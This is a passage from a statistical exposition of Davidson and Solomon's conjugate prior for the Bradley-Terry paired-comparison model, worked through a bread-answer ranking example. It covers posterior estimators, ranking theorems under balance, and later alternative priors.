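$$f(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_t) = K\,\frac{\prod_i \pi_i^{\,s^0_i}}{\prod_{i<j}(\pi_i+\pi_j)^{\,n^0_{ij}}}, \qquad \pi_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i \pi_i = 1.$$

In the numerator, $s^0_i$ is item $i$'s imaginary score, the total of its imaginary wins over all opponents. In the denominator, each imaginary comparison of $i$ with $j$ contributes one factor $\pi_i+\pi_j$. The fraction is a product of Bradley-Terry probabilities, one for each imaginary comparison. The constant $K$ makes the total probability one.

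Take three responses with one imaginary win each way per pair. Every response has an imaginary score of 2, every pair has two imaginary comparisons, and the prior is

$$f = K\,\frac{\pi_A^2\,\pi_B^2\,\pi_C^2}{(\pi_A+\pi_B)^2(\pi_A+\pi_C)^2(\pi_B+\pi_C)^2}.$$

The prior density is highest when the three worths are equal. It is about a third as high at worths of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and about 1/600 as high at 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. The prior therefore favours equal worths, but gives moderate differences much more weight than extreme ones.

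With only two items, the worths add up to one, so the denominator equals one and the formula reduces to the beta prior for a single coin. With no imaginary comparisons, the density is flat and the posterior has the same shape as the likelihood.

The form of the Bradley-Terry model explains why such a prior exists. Hamilton and colleagues describe the model as an exponential family, a class of models in which the data enter the likelihood only through certain totals, here the scores. These models generally have a conjugate prior, found by replacing the observed totals with invented ones.

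### What the experimenter has to state

The experimenter fills in a table of imaginary results. For each pair of items $i$ and $j$, she imagines $n^0_{ij}$ comparisons and states how many $i$ would win. The share of wins expresses her belief, and the number of comparisons expresses her confidence in it. Davidson and Solomon took this interpretation from Robert Winkler, who in 1967 had described priors as "equivalent prior sample information".

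Suppose two experimenters both expect A to beat B seven times in ten. One writes 7–3 and the other writes 70–30. B then wins eight of ten real votes. If we look at this pair alone, the first experimenter's counts become 9–11, and her most probable value for A's chance of winning drops from 0.70 to 0.45. The second experimenter's counts become 72–38, and her value drops only to 0.65.

The entries need not be whole numbers, and the experimenter can leave some pairs blank. If she writes 3–1 for A over B, 3–1 for B over C and nothing for A and C, the odds still multiply as before, so the prior peaks at worths that give A a 0.9 chance of beating C.

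The prior formula contains only the imaginary scores and the numbers of comparisons, so the experimenter could supply these directly, but she could easily give numbers that no set of results can produce. The scores must add up to the total number of comparisons, and no item can win more comparisons than it takes part in. For example, four imaginary comparisons per pair among three responses make 12 comparisons in total, so scores of 7, 4 and 2 are impossible because they add up to 13.

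Scores can pass those two checks and still be impossible. With four items and one comparison per pair, scores of 3, 3, 0 and 0 pass both, but two items cannot both have won all their comparisons if they met each other. Any table of non-negative wins avoids these contradictions. Davidson and Solomon therefore thought that the table was "likely to be more effective" for drawing out an experimenter's beliefs. This was their judgement, as they describe no trial with experimenters and analyse no data in the 1972 text.

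The table has a peculiarity of its own, which is that different tables can express the same prior. Here are two, together with a third that the prior itself implies:

| | First experimenter | Second experimenter | Implied by the prior's peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 3–1 | 2–2 | 2.72–1.28 |
| B over C | 3–1 | 2–2 | 2.72–1.28 |
| A over C | 3–1 | 4–0 | 3.28–0.72 |

The first experimenter thinks that the better response wins three times in four, whichever pair the judges see. The second thinks that B is evenly matched with both A and C, but that A always beats C. In both tables the scores are 6, 4 and 2 and each pair has four comparisons, so the formula gives the same prior. To turn the first table into the second, we reverse one of A's wins over B, one of B's wins over C and C's only win over A. Each item loses one win and gains one, so no score changes.

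Neither experimenter's table satisfies the Bradley-Terry rule that odds multiply along a chain, so the prior cannot reproduce either one. The prior peaks at worths that give A a 0.68 chance against B, B a 0.68 chance against C, and A a 0.82 chance against C. Multiplying these probabilities by four gives the last column, a third table with the same scores. Davidson and Solomon interpreted any table this way, as stating the number of comparisons for each pair and the probabilities at the prior's peak. A careful experimenter would calculate those probabilities and check that she believes them before collecting any votes.

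Davidson and Solomon's priors cannot represent a belief split between two separate possibilities, although the two wrote that the priors could represent a wide variety of beliefs. Suppose an experimenter knows that one of two responses is far better but suspects that an assistant swapped the labels. She thinks that A is either much better or much worse than B. Entering 5–5 would express the opposite belief, because that prior peaks at equality. Any table that satisfies Ford's connectedness condition gives a prior with only one peak, so no such table can express her view.

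### Adding the real votes

Multiplying the prior by the likelihood adds the exponents, and the posterior has the same formula with new counts:

$$w^1_{ij} = w^0_{ij} + w_{ij}, \qquad s^1_i = s^0_i + s_i, \qquad n^1_{ij} = n^0_{ij} + n_{ij}.$$

The superscript one marks the posterior counts. If more votes arrive later, the experimenter adds those too. The order of the batches does not affect the result, because the posterior from each batch serves as the prior for the next.

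In the three-response example after the flipped vote, A has won all eight of its comparisons and no finite worth fits. One imaginary win each way per pair changes the counts as follows:

| | Real votes | Imaginary comparisons | Posterior counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 4–0 | 1–1 | 5–1 |
| A over C | 4–0 | 1–1 | 5–1 |
| B over C | 3–1 | 1–1 | 4–2 |

The scores rise from 8, 3 and 1 to 10, 5 and 3, and the posterior is

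$$f \propto \frac{\pi_A^{10}\,\pi_B^{5}\,\pi_C^{3}}{(\pi_A+\pi_B)^6(\pi_A+\pi_C)^6(\pi_B+\pi_C)^6}.$$

B and C now each have a win over A, so the connectedness condition holds and the posterior has a single peak at finite worths. With B and C held at worths of 3 and 1, the likelihood kept rising with A's worth, but the posterior at a worth of 100 is about a fifteenth of its height at 10, and at 1,000 it is about a twelve-hundredth of that height.

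A single imaginary win for C over A, which is a smaller addition, would also have worked, because it closes the loop on the chain of wins from A to B to C already in the real votes. Davidson and Solomon note that the posterior counts satisfy the condition whenever either the real or the imaginary counts do. Here the posterior counts satisfy it even though neither set does alone.

However, adding only that win would express a belief that C beats A, which the experimenter may not hold. Adding one win each way for every pair treats the three responses alike, but 6 of the 18 comparisons behind the posterior are then imaginary. If judges had voted 400 times on each pair instead of four, those six would hardly affect the result.

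### How many imaginary comparisons to add

Davidson and Solomon left the number to the experimenter's confidence, which is hard to judge when she has no particular opinion and only wants to avoid infinite estimates. Glickman (2026), in *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players*, offers a way to choose it. Like the table above, his method gives every pair the same number $\delta$ of imaginary wins in each direction, and he calls these additions pseudo-games. To set $\delta$, the analyst supposes that A has beaten B in the only game that either has played, and decides how likely A should be to win the next one. The counts are $1+\delta$ wins in $1+2\delta$ games, so an answer of $q$ gives

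$$q = \frac{1+\delta}{1+2\delta}, \qquad \delta = \frac{1-q}{2q-1}.$$

An answer of 2/3 gives $\delta = 1$, the value in the bread example. An answer of 0.9 gives $\delta = 1/8$, or an eighth of a win for each item, and 0.99 gives $\delta = 1/98$.

An analyst can also choose $\delta$ from the data. Glickman repeatedly fitted the model to nine tenths of the 2,430 games in the 2025 Major League Baseball season and looked for the value that best predicted the remaining tenth, which was about 1.26. With 30 teams there are 435 pairs, so this amounts to roughly 1,095 imaginary games, nearly one for every two real ones. Adding them lowered the estimated chance that Milwaukee, the strongest team, would beat Colorado, the weakest, from 0.80 to 0.71. Ordinary maximum likelihood worked on these data, so the imaginary games served only to improve predictions. A prior chosen in this way does not represent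 what anyone believed before the season. Glickman's article is evidence that the device is still useful, but not that he took it from Davidson and Solomon, because he does not cite the 1973 paper.

Adding a fixed number of imaginary comparisons per pair also makes the prior stronger as the set grows. One win each way gives each item four imaginary comparisons when there are three items and 198 when there are a hundred. If judges compare each of those hundred items only twenty times, the imaginary comparisons far outnumber the real ones. Whelan's *Prior Distributions for the Bradley-Terry Model of Paired Comparisons* (2017) includes this dependence on the number of items among its objections to the 1973 prior. Yan mentions that Annis and Wu limited the total in 2006 by adding $1/[2(t-1)]$ of a win each way to every pair of $t$ items, so each item receives half an imaginary win and half an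 imaginary loss, however many opponents it has.

The size of the addition can even change the ranking. In one of Yan's examples, which has four items, item 1 beat item 2 by 2–1 and beat item 4 once, and item 4 beat item 3 by 2–1. Adding 0.1 of a win each way to all six pairs ranks the items 1, 2, 4, 3, but adding 0.5 ranks them 1, 4, 2, 3. Yan proposed adding wins only to pairs that had been compared, and the order then stayed at 1, 2, 4, 3 for every addition he tried between 0.001 and 2. He suspected that under his rule the size of the addition never affects the order, but he did not prove it for unbalanced data. In Davidson and Solomon's terms, all these proposals are ways of filling in the table, and an experimenter with real opinions about the items need not use any of them.

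### The Dirichlet distribution and the missing constant

There is a more familiar distribution for positive numbers that add up to one, the Dirichlet distribution. It extends the beta distribution to several quantities, and its density is proportional to

$$\pi_1^{a_1-1}\,\pi_2^{a_2-1}\cdots\pi_t^{a_t-1}.$$

Davidson and Solomon considered the Dirichlet distribution as a prior and found that it does not fit the model neatly. Its density has no factors of the form $\pi_i+\pi_j$, but every real comparison introduces one. If an experimenter starts with a Dirichlet prior for three or more items, the posterior after the first comparison is therefore not Dirichlet. The only Dirichlet prior in their family is the flat one, which represents no imaginary comparisons.

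But they also showed that each of their priors is an infinite mixture of Dirichlet distributions. In a mixture, we first pick one distribution at random according to fixed weights and then draw the worths from it. The argument uses the fact that the worths add up to one, so that with three items $\pi_A+\pi_B = 1-\pi_C$. In the example's posterior, the factor for A and B then expands into a series:

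$$\frac{1}{(\pi_A+\pi_B)^6} = \frac{1}{(1-\pi_C)^6} = 1 + 6\pi_C + 21\pi_C^2 + 56\pi_C^3 + \cdots$$

The other two factors expand in the same way, in powers of $\pi_B$ and $\pi_A$. Multiplying the three series by the numerator gives an endless sum of terms

$$\pi_A^{10+a}\,\pi_B^{5+b}\,\pi_C^{3+c}, \qquad a, b, c = 0, 1, 2, \dots,$$

all with positive coefficients. Each term is a Dirichlet density apart from its constant, with parameters $11+a$, $6+b$ and $4+c$.

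The same expansion shows why $K$ is hard to calculate. The integral of each term has a simple formula,

$$\frac{(10+a)!\,(5+b)!\,(3+c)!}{(20+a+b+c)!},$$

and $K$ is one divided by the sum of all these integrals, each multiplied by its coefficient. Unfortunately the first few terms are a poor guide to the sum. With $b$ and $c$ at zero, the term for $a=1$ contributes 3.1 times as much as the one for $a=0$, the term for $a=2$ contributes 6 times as much, and the term for $a=5$ contributes 14 times as much. The contributions do shrink eventually, but an analyst needs many of them. If she stops where $a+b+c$ reaches 50, she has 23,426 terms for three items. The same cut-off for ten items leaves about 75 billion, and each coefficient is then itself a sum over the many ways in which the expansions can produce that term.

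The experimenter can find the posterior mode without knowing $K$, because multiplying a curve by a constant does not move its peak. To find the posterior mean, or the probability that A is truly better than B, she needs either the constant or a method that avoids it. Davidson and Solomon used the series to prove a result about rankings and did not propose it as a practical way to compute such quantities.

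### What was new in the method

Davidson and Solomon credited the model to Zermelo, to Bradley and Terry, and to Ford, all of whom had estimated worths from the results alone. They owed most to Ford, whose condition for a finite maximum likelihood estimate became their condition for a single peak in the prior and the posterior. His iterative calculation finds that peak once the posterior counts replace the real ones. For the imaginary table, the condition means that the experimenter has not ruled out in advance that some item in one group might beat some item in another.

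Davidson and Solomon took the general recipe for conjugate priors from Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer's 1961 book on statistical decision theory. Statisticians had also added invented counts to data before. Glickman traces a simpler version to two 1956 papers, one by Haldane and one by Anscombe. The Haldane-Anscombe correction adds a small constant to each cell of a two-by-two table so that a zero does not make the log odds infinite. Because the constant is the same in every cell, it does not represent a belief about which outcome is likelier.

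Davidson and Solomon's contribution was to turn such counts into a probability distribution over Bradley-Terry worths. The experimenter can enter a different belief and confidence for each pair, and the model combines them into one consistent set of worths. *Bayesian Paired Comparison with the bpcs package* (Mattos and Ramos, 2021) attributes the first Bayesian formulation of the Bradley-Terry model to the 1973 paper.

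## Turning the posterior into estimates and a ranking

The posterior is a distribution over every possible set of worths, but an experimenter choosing among three answers about bread wants a single set of numbers, or at least a ranking. Davidson and Solomon proposed two estimators, the posterior mode and the posterior mean, and showed that in a balanced experiment she can rank the items without computing either.

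### The posterior mode

The posterior mode solves the same fitting equations as maximum likelihood, with the combined counts in place of the real ones, so each item's expected number of wins equals its real plus imaginary wins. In the bread example after the flipped vote, the combined scores are 10, 5 and 3, with six comparisons per pair. Let $x$ be the odds of A over B and $y$ the odds of B over C, so that the odds of A over C are $xy$. Dividing the equations for A and B by six gives

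$$\frac{x}{1+x} + \frac{xy}{1+xy} = \frac{10}{6}, \qquad \frac{1}{1+x} + \frac{y}{1+y} = \frac{5}{6}.$$

The solution is $x = 3.92$ and $y = 1.70$.

| | Real votes | Combined counts | Share of combined wins | Probability at the mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 4–0 | 5–1 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| A over C | 4–0 | 5–1 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| B over C | 3–1 | 4–2 | 0.67 | 0.63 |

A has the same record against B as against C, but the mode gives it a better chance against C because B usually beats C. The worths, scaled to add up to one, are 0.71 for A, 0.18 for B and 0.11 for C. If the combined counts fail Ford's condition, Davidson and Solomon suggested splitting the items into groups that each satisfy it.

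### The posterior mean

The posterior mean is the estimate with the smallest expected squared error. The expected squared error of any guess $g$ is the posterior variance plus $(\text{mean} - g)^2$, and only the second term depends on $g$.

The two estimators can differ a good deal when data are few. Take just two items with combined counts of 5–1, and let $\theta$ be the first item's chance of winning. The posterior is proportional to $\theta^5(1-\theta)$. Its mode is 5/6, or 0.83, and its mean is

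$$\frac{5+1}{6+2} = 0.75.$$

The mean is lower because the curve has a long tail towards small values of $\theta$. Guessing 0.75 gives an expected squared error of 0.021, compared with 0.028 for guessing 0.83. Under the multi-binomial model, where every pair has its own probability, this formula applies to each pair separately, with one added to the wins and two to the comparisons.

The mean also stays strictly between 0 and 1 when the mode is at either limit. With four wins in four votes and no imaginary comparisons, the mode is 1 but the mean is 5/6, because the flat prior leaves some probability on values of $\theta$ below 1.

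With three or more items the mean has no such simple formula. The posterior is an infinite mixture of Dirichlet distributions, and Davidson and Solomon wrote its mean as the weighted average of their means. In the bread example, the component numbered $(a, b, c)$ gives A a mean worth of

$$\frac{11+a}{21+a+b+c}.$$

The first component alone puts A at 11/21, or 0.52, which is well below the full posterior mean. Numerical integration of the whole posterior gives means of about 0.62, 0.23 and 0.15. These are closer together than the worths at the mode, and they imply that A beats B with probability 0.73, compared with 0.80 at the mode.

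### Both estimates depend on the scale

Suppose the experimenter works with log-worths instead of worths. For two items, this means replacing $\theta$ with the log odds $\ln[\theta/(1-\theta)]$. Her beliefs are the same, but the new scale stretches the regions near 0 and 1, which spreads the probability there more thinly. The density picks up a factor of $\theta(1-\theta)$ and becomes proportional to $\theta^6(1-\theta)^2$. For the same 5–1 record, the mode moves from $\theta = 5/6$ to $\theta = 6/8$, or 0.75.

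The mean also depends on the scale. The average log odds are 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 = 1.28, which corresponds to a probability of 0.78. Squared error in log odds is a different penalty from squared error in probability, so the best estimate is different. Only the posterior median, about 0.77, gives the same probability on both scales. Davidson and Solomon defined both of their estimators for worths that add up to one, so in small samples their results are likely to differ somewhat from those of a program that uses log-worths.

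### Posterior balance and acceptable loss

If the experimenter only wants a ranking, most of these differences can disappear. Davidson and Solomon's condition for this is posterior balance, which means that every pair has the same total number of real and imaginary comparisons. Balance depends on the number of comparisons, not on who wins them, so she can arrange it in advance. If she has imagined four comparisons of A with B, two of A with C and none of B with C, she can reach ten per pair by collecting six, eight and ten votes respectively. She then collects the fewest votes on the pair she was most confident about.

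To say that one ranking is better than another, we need a loss function, which is a number $L(\pi, d)$ for how bad it would be to announce the ranking $d$ if the true worths were $\pi$. The Bayes ranking is the one with the lowest expected loss under the posterior. Davidson and Solomon called a loss function acceptable if it meets two conditions:

1. Relabelling the items, in the worths and the ranking alike, does not change the loss.
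2. If $i$ is at least as good as $j$ and the ranking has $i$ ahead of $j$, exchanging the two does not reduce the loss.

Acceptable losses include the number of pairs in the wrong order, the sum of squared errors in the ranks, and a loss of one whenever the item ranked first is not truly the best. A bakery that loses money only when its own loaf ranks too low has an unacceptable loss function, because the loss changes if we swap the labels on the loaves.

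Davidson and Solomon's first theorem states that, under posterior balance, ranking the items by combined score gives the lowest expected loss for every acceptable loss function. The experimenter adds up each item's real and imaginary wins and sorts the totals. She doesn't need to know the constant $K$ or choose a particular acceptable loss function.

### Why exchanging two items cannot help

The published argument sums over all orderings of the items, but its key step involves only two items. Let $i$ have a combined score at least as high as $j$'s. For any set of worths $\pi$ with $\pi_i > \pi_j$, let $\pi'$ be the same set with those two worths swapped.

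Under balance, the posterior's denominator contains every sum $\pi_k + \pi_l$ raised to the same power. Exchanging two worths only rearranges these factors, so the denominator is the same for $\pi$ and $\pi'$. The numerators differ, and if $f$ is the posterior density, then

$$\frac{f(\pi)}{f(\pi')} = \left(\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_j}\right)^{s^1_i - s^1_j} \ge 1.$$

In the bread example, A's score is five higher than B's, so the density at worths of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for A, B and C is $3.5^5$, or about 525, times the density at 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1.

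Now compare a ranking $d$ that has $i$ ahead of $j$ with the ranking $d'$ that exchanges them. By the first condition, announcing $d$ when the worths are $\pi'$ is exactly as bad as announcing $d'$ when they are $\pi$, and the other way round. The two mirror images together therefore contribute

$$\bigl[L(\pi, d') - L(\pi, d)\bigr]\,\bigl[f(\pi) - f(\pi')\bigr]$$

to the expected loss of $d'$ minus that of $d$. The first bracket cannot be negative, by the second condition, and neither can the second, by the ratio above. Adding up over all mirror pairs shows that $d'$ is never better than $d$. If a ranking has a lower-scoring item ahead of a higher-scoring one, we can exchange them without raising the expected loss, and enough exchanges turn any ranking into the order of the scores.

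### The two estimators agree under balance

Davidson and Solomon's second theorem is that, under balance, the posterior mode and the posterior mean both put the items in this same order. For the mode, Yan gives an identity that makes it plain. If every pair has $n$ comparisons and $\pi$ now stands for the fitted worths,

$$s_i - s_j = n \sum_k \frac{\pi_k\,(\pi_i - \pi_j)}{(\pi_i + \pi_k)(\pi_j + \pi_k)}.$$

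Everything in the sum is positive except possibly $\pi_i - \pi_j$, so the item with more wins has the larger worth. Davidson and Solomon proved the same ordering for the mean by pairing the terms of their infinite series. The mirror images give a shorter proof, since each pair contributes $(\pi_i - \pi_j)[f(\pi) - f(\pi')]$ to the difference between the two means. In the bread example, the combined scores (10, 5 and 3), the modes (0.71, 0.18 and 0.11) and the means (0.62, 0.23 and 0.15) all rank the answers A, B, C.

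A neutral prior therefore does not change the ranking when the real votes are balanced. It adds the same number of imaginary wins each way to every pair, which raises all the scores equally. The real scores of 8, 3 and 1 already gave the order A, B, C, even though they gave no finite worth for A. The prior can change the order only if the imaginary scores favour some items over others. C would rank above B only if its imaginary score exceeded B's by more than two.

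### What came from Bühlmann and Huber

Davidson and Solomon took the definition of acceptable loss and the outline of the proof from a 1963 paper by Hans Bühlmann and Peter Huber. Without using a prior, Bühlmann and Huber proved that in balanced experiments, sorting by observed wins is the best of the ranking methods that treat all items alike, for every acceptable loss and whatever the true worths. Conversely, they proved that sorting by wins has this property only if the Bradley-Terry model is true.

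Hamilton and colleagues credit the same paper with a related derivation of the model. Suppose the scores contain all the information in the data about the worths. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, reversing all three results changes no one's score, so both sets of results must give the same information about the worths. Requiring this of every such cycle implies that odds multiply, which leads to the Bradley-Terry formula.

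The theorem's guarantee depends on the model being right, because Bühlmann and Huber showed that counting wins is best for every acceptable loss only under the Bradley-Terry model. Counting wins may still be a good idea under some other models. In 1983 Stephen Goddard objected to ranking the contestants in a round-robin tournament by their victories. A reply in the same journal, *Rankings from Round-Robin Tournaments*, argued that his own criterion failed on the same objections and described a general class of competition models that lead back to counting victories.

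### When counting wins goes wrong

Without balance, an item can collect wins simply by appearing often. Suppose the combined counts are as follows:

| | Combined counts | Probability at the mode |
|---|---|---|
| B over A | 3–1 | 0.66 |
| A over C | 9–3 | 0.72 |
| B over C | 3–1 | 0.84 |

B won three quarters of its comparisons with A and three quarters of those with C, but sorting by wins puts A first, because A has 10 wins, B has 6 and C has 4. A has the most wins only because it was compared with C twelve times, while B was compared with C four times. The posterior mode takes the opponents into account and puts B first, with a worth of 1.97 when A's is set to 1 and C's is 0.39.

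Ranking by winning percentage would fix this case, since B won 75 per cent and A won 62.5 per cent, but it does not work in general. Suppose that A beat B 12–8, B beat C 18–2, and nobody compared A with C. B's winning percentage is 65 and A's is 60. The fitted odds are 1.5 to 1 for A over B and 9 to 1 for B over C, so the mode puts A first. B's percentage is higher only because half of its comparisons were with a weak opponent. Fang and colleagues describe this as a general problem with counting methods, which use each item's own results and ignore indirect comparisons through other items. These methods are, however, fast and robust.

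Gu and Koenker (2021), in *Ranking and Selection from Pairwise Comparisons*, compared ranking methods in a simulation with 100 players. When they paired players at random, counting wins recovered the true order about as well as more elaborate methods. When they paired players of similar ability, as many leagues and chess tournaments do, counting wins did badly because strong and weak players alike won about half their games. Maximum likelihood did much better, and methods that moved its estimates closer together improved the ranking modestly.

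Gu and Koenker also ranked 86 journals in statistics and econometrics, treating each citation as a win for the cited journal. The *Annals of Probability* came third by maximum likelihood, fourth by posterior mean and thirteenth by counting. The other journals seldom cite it, but it almost never cites them, and this imbalance raises its rating in the model. The example shows that mode-like and mean-like estimates can give similar ranks when counting gives a very different one. It does not test Davidson and Solomon's prior, because the posterior means use a prior that Gu and Koenker estimated from the data.

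Ranking teams by fitted strengths instead of their records sometimes changes very little. For the 2008 season, the National Football League chose twelve playoff seeds by division titles and winning percentages, although teams did not all face the same opponents. When Yan chose the seeds again using fitted strengths that allowed for ties and home advantage, only one of the twelve was different, with New England replacing Miami.

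### The question left open

Davidson and Solomon ended by calling the Bayes ranking without posterior balance an interesting and unsolved problem, along with how far that ranking agrees with their two estimators. (They also left open how best to choose the number of comparisons for each pair.) An example shows why no single ranking could settle it. Judges have compared A and B a thousand times and split 500–500. A new item, N, has split 1–1 with each of them. These are combined counts, so the posterior is proportional to

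$$\frac{\pi_A^{501}\,\pi_B^{501}\,\pi_N^{2}}{(\pi_A+\pi_B)^{1000}(\pi_A+\pi_N)^{2}(\pi_B+\pi_N)^{2}}.$$

A and B are almost certainly close together, while N could be far above them or far below.

| Ranking rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Combined wins | A and B level, N far behind |
| Posterior mode | All three level |
| Posterior mean worth | N first, narrowly |
| Probability of being the best | N first, with 0.47 against 0.26 each |
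| Average rank | N last, narrowly |

N has the best chance of being the top item because, if it is better than A, it is probably better than B as well, while A and B share the chance of first place when N is not the best. But N is also very likely to be the worst of the three, and its average rank is 2.03, against 1.99 for each of the others. An experimenter should put N first if she loses only when her first choice is not the best, but last if her loss is the squared error in the ranks. Both losses are acceptable, so without balance the best ranking depends on which one she uses.

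For a particular loss, the problem can have a clear answer. Squared error in the ranks is one such case, which Nan Laird and Thomas Louis studied in 1989 for normally distributed abilities. As Gu and Koenker explain, the best estimate of an item's rank is then its posterior average, and we can find it by adding up probabilities. If first place counts as rank 1, item $i$'s average rank is

$$1 + \sum_{j \ne i} P(\pi_j > \pi_i \mid \text{data}).$$

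Gu and Koenker also observe that ranking by posterior mean agrees with ranking by maximum likelihood when the design is balanced, but may not when it is unbalanced. This is close to Davidson and Solomon's second theorem, although Gu and Koenker work in a different setting, where they treat the maximum likelihood estimates as approximately normal and estimate the prior from them.

Singh (1976), in *A Note on Paired Comparison Rankings*, proposed instead choosing the order that minimises a chi-square statistic, a standard measure of the mismatch between observed and expected counts. With one comparison per pair, his ranking contradicts as few of the observed results as possible. That is a sensible aim, but the resulting ranking need not have the lowest expected loss under a posterior. Many analysts simply sort by the mode, as *Estimation of partial rankings from sparse, noisy comparisons* (2025)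 describes, whether or not the data are balanced.

The choice matters less as comparisons accumulate. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, the posterior probability of the true ranking approaches one, and so does the chance that sorting by posterior mean log-worth gives that ranking. In the last step of the proof, no pair can be in the wrong order once every estimate is off by less than half the smallest gap between any two true log-worths. The result therefore requires a fixed set of items, no two of them equally good. When two items are nearly equal, the experimenter may need a very large number of comparisons.

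## Choosing among later priors and computing the posterior

Davidson and Solomon's prior is convenient because combining it with the votes gives a posterior of the same form. Later statisticians gave up some of that convenience to express beliefs that a table of wins and losses cannot represent. This made the posterior harder to compute, which was a serious obstacle for a time.

### Normal, Dirichlet and gamma priors

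In 1977 Leonard proposed a normal prior on the log-worths. According to Mattos and Ramos, he objected that the conjugate family becomes inflexible and hard to interpret once the model includes explanatory variables or other extensions. Suppose the experimenter with the bread answers thinks length affects preference, and writes each log-worth as a weighted sum of the answer's features. She then needs a prior for the weight on length, and a table of imaginary wins between answers does not give her one directly. With Leonard's approach, she gives the weight a mean and a standard deviation, as she would a log-worth.

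The standard deviation is easier to choose when it is translated into odds. If the log-worths are independent with mean zero and standard deviation 1, half of all pairs have odds closer than 2.6 to 1. With a standard deviation of 3, half of all pairs have odds more lopsided than 17 to 1. That is a strong claim about five answers to the same question, even though the prior may look cautious and vague.

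A normal prior can also include correlations between items' log-worths. If two answers differ only in a comma, the experimenter can give their log-worths a high correlation, so that votes for one raise the estimate for the other. Whelan shows that the correlations must differ between pairs to do more than change the variance. If every pair has the same correlation $\rho$, the prior is equivalent to independent normal priors with their variance multiplied by $1-\rho$. *Comparative Judgement Modeling to Map Forced Marriage at Local Levels* (2022) compares wards (small local areas) and allows their log-worths to be correlated.

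In 1984, Chen and Smith used a Dirichlet prior, which Davidson and Solomon had considered but not adopted. The experimenter states one positive number $a_i$ for each item. Before any votes, the probability that $i$ beats $j$ has a Beta$(a_i, a_j)$ distribution. With numbers of 6, 2 and 2 for A, B and C, she expects A to win 75 per cent of the time against either of the others, and B and C to be evenly matched. This is less work than filling in a table, but it gives her less control. Her confidence about a pair depends on $a_i + a_j$, so she cannot become more confident about B against C without also changing her beliefs about A.

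Caron and Doucet (2010; journal version 2012), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference for Generalized Bradley-Terry Models*, gave each worth an independent gamma prior, with density proportional to $\pi_i^{a-1}e^{-b\pi_i}$. Dividing the worths by their total turns this into a Dirichlet prior with every $a_i$ equal to $a$. The parameter $b$ affects only the total, and the choice probabilities don't depend on the total. The gamma prior is therefore equivalent to Chen and Smith's prior with equal $a_i$ for the normalized worths, and its advantage is computational.

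In Caron and Doucet's analysis of the 2002 NASCAR season, such a prior greatly lowered the estimate for a driver with little data. They used the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings of more than two competitors. P. Jones entered one race and came fourth. Maximum likelihood gave him a log-worth of 2.74, above M. Martin's 0.67, although Martin had entered all 36 races and had the best average finish of the regular drivers. The posterior means were 0.11 for Jones and 0.79 for Martin, with standard deviations of 0.48 and 0.17.

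### Whelan's four requirements

Whelan wanted to rate sports teams from their results alone, so he looked for priors that build in no opinions about particular teams. He set four requirements:

1. Exchanging two teams' names does not change the prior.
2. Exchanging the meaning of winning and losing does not change the prior, apart from reversing the scale.
3. The prior's total probability is finite, so that it can be scaled to one.
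4. Removing a team that has played no games does not change the prior for the others.

The 1973 prior meets the first requirement only if it uses the same imaginary counts for every item and pair, and it then still fails the fourth. Suppose we enter one imaginary win each way for every pair, and A has beaten B in the only real comparison. If A and B are the only items, the posterior mean probability that A wins again is 0.60. Adding an item C that nobody has compared with anything lowers it to 0.58. With 98 such items it is about 0.505, so the real win has almost no effect. This happens because each added item brings imaginary comparisons with both A and B, which pull their estimated strengths towards each other.

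The second requirement means that the analysis should reach the same conclusions if judges are asked which of two answers is worse instead of which is better, which reverses every vote if they are consistent. The 1973 prior may not meet this requirement, because Davidson and Solomon stated its density for worths that add up to one. For three answers, the flat prior, which is also a Dirichlet prior, gives a probability of 1/7 that one answer's worth is at most a tenth of each of the others, but only 1/22 that one answer's worth is at least ten times each of the others. The possible worths form a triangle, which has more room near its edges, where one worth is small, than near its corners, where one is large.

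The difference can affect conclusions from a small experiment. After the flipped vote in the bread example, A had beaten both B and C 4–0, and B had beaten C 3–1. With the flat prior, the posterior probability that B is better than C is 0.82. If the judges had answered the opposite question and reversed every vote, that probability would be 0.78. The posterior mode on Davidson and Solomon's scale does not have this problem, because its fitting equations treat wins and losses alike.

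Whelan points out that dropping the sum-to-one constraint restores the symmetry, though the prior still fails the fourth requirement. He gives a formula for imaginary scores that would restore the symmetry with the constraint in place, but the derivation is missing a square root. Each item's imaginary score should be one lower than its table implies.

Two of the priors he examined meet all four requirements. One is an independent normal prior with the same mean and variance for every log-worth. The other is the fictitious-opponent prior described below. Both treat the items separately, so removing an item doesn't change the prior on the others.

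Someone running a taste test has much less reason to insist on all four requirements than a league that admits new teams every season. If she has good reason to expect one pudding to win, she won't want the first. The second matters if she reports posterior means or probabilities from a handful of votes, but its effect shrinks as votes accumulate. The fourth has no practical effect if she fixes the list of puddings before the test and chooses her imaginary counts for that list.

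### A fictitious opponent

Instead of adding imaginary comparisons between the real items, we can let each item play a fictitious opponent whose worth is fixed at 1. If each item wins $\eta$ of these games and loses $\eta$, the prior density of its log-worth is proportional to

$$\left(\frac{\pi_i}{1+\pi_i}\right)^{\eta}\left(\frac{1}{1+\pi_i}\right)^{\eta}.$$

With $\eta = 1$, an item's probability of beating the opponent is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and its log-worth has a standard deviation of about 1.8. With $\eta = 1/2$, which Whelan says a 1993 rating of American college hockey teams used, the standard deviation is about 3.1. Fewer imaginary games therefore allow larger differences between items.

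For the bread example, take one win and one loss each. The scores rise from 8, 3 and 1 to 9, 4 and 2, and A's fitting equation becomes

$$9 = 4\,\frac{\pi_A}{\pi_A+\pi_B} + 4\,\frac{\pi_A}{\pi_A+\pi_C} + 2\,\frac{\pi_A}{\pi_A+1}.$$

The equations for B and C have the same form. The solution is 5.37 for A, 0.69 for B and 0.33 for C, which gives these probabilities:

| | One imaginary win each way per pair | One win and one loss against the opponent |
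|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| A over C | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| B over C | 0.63 | 0.68 |

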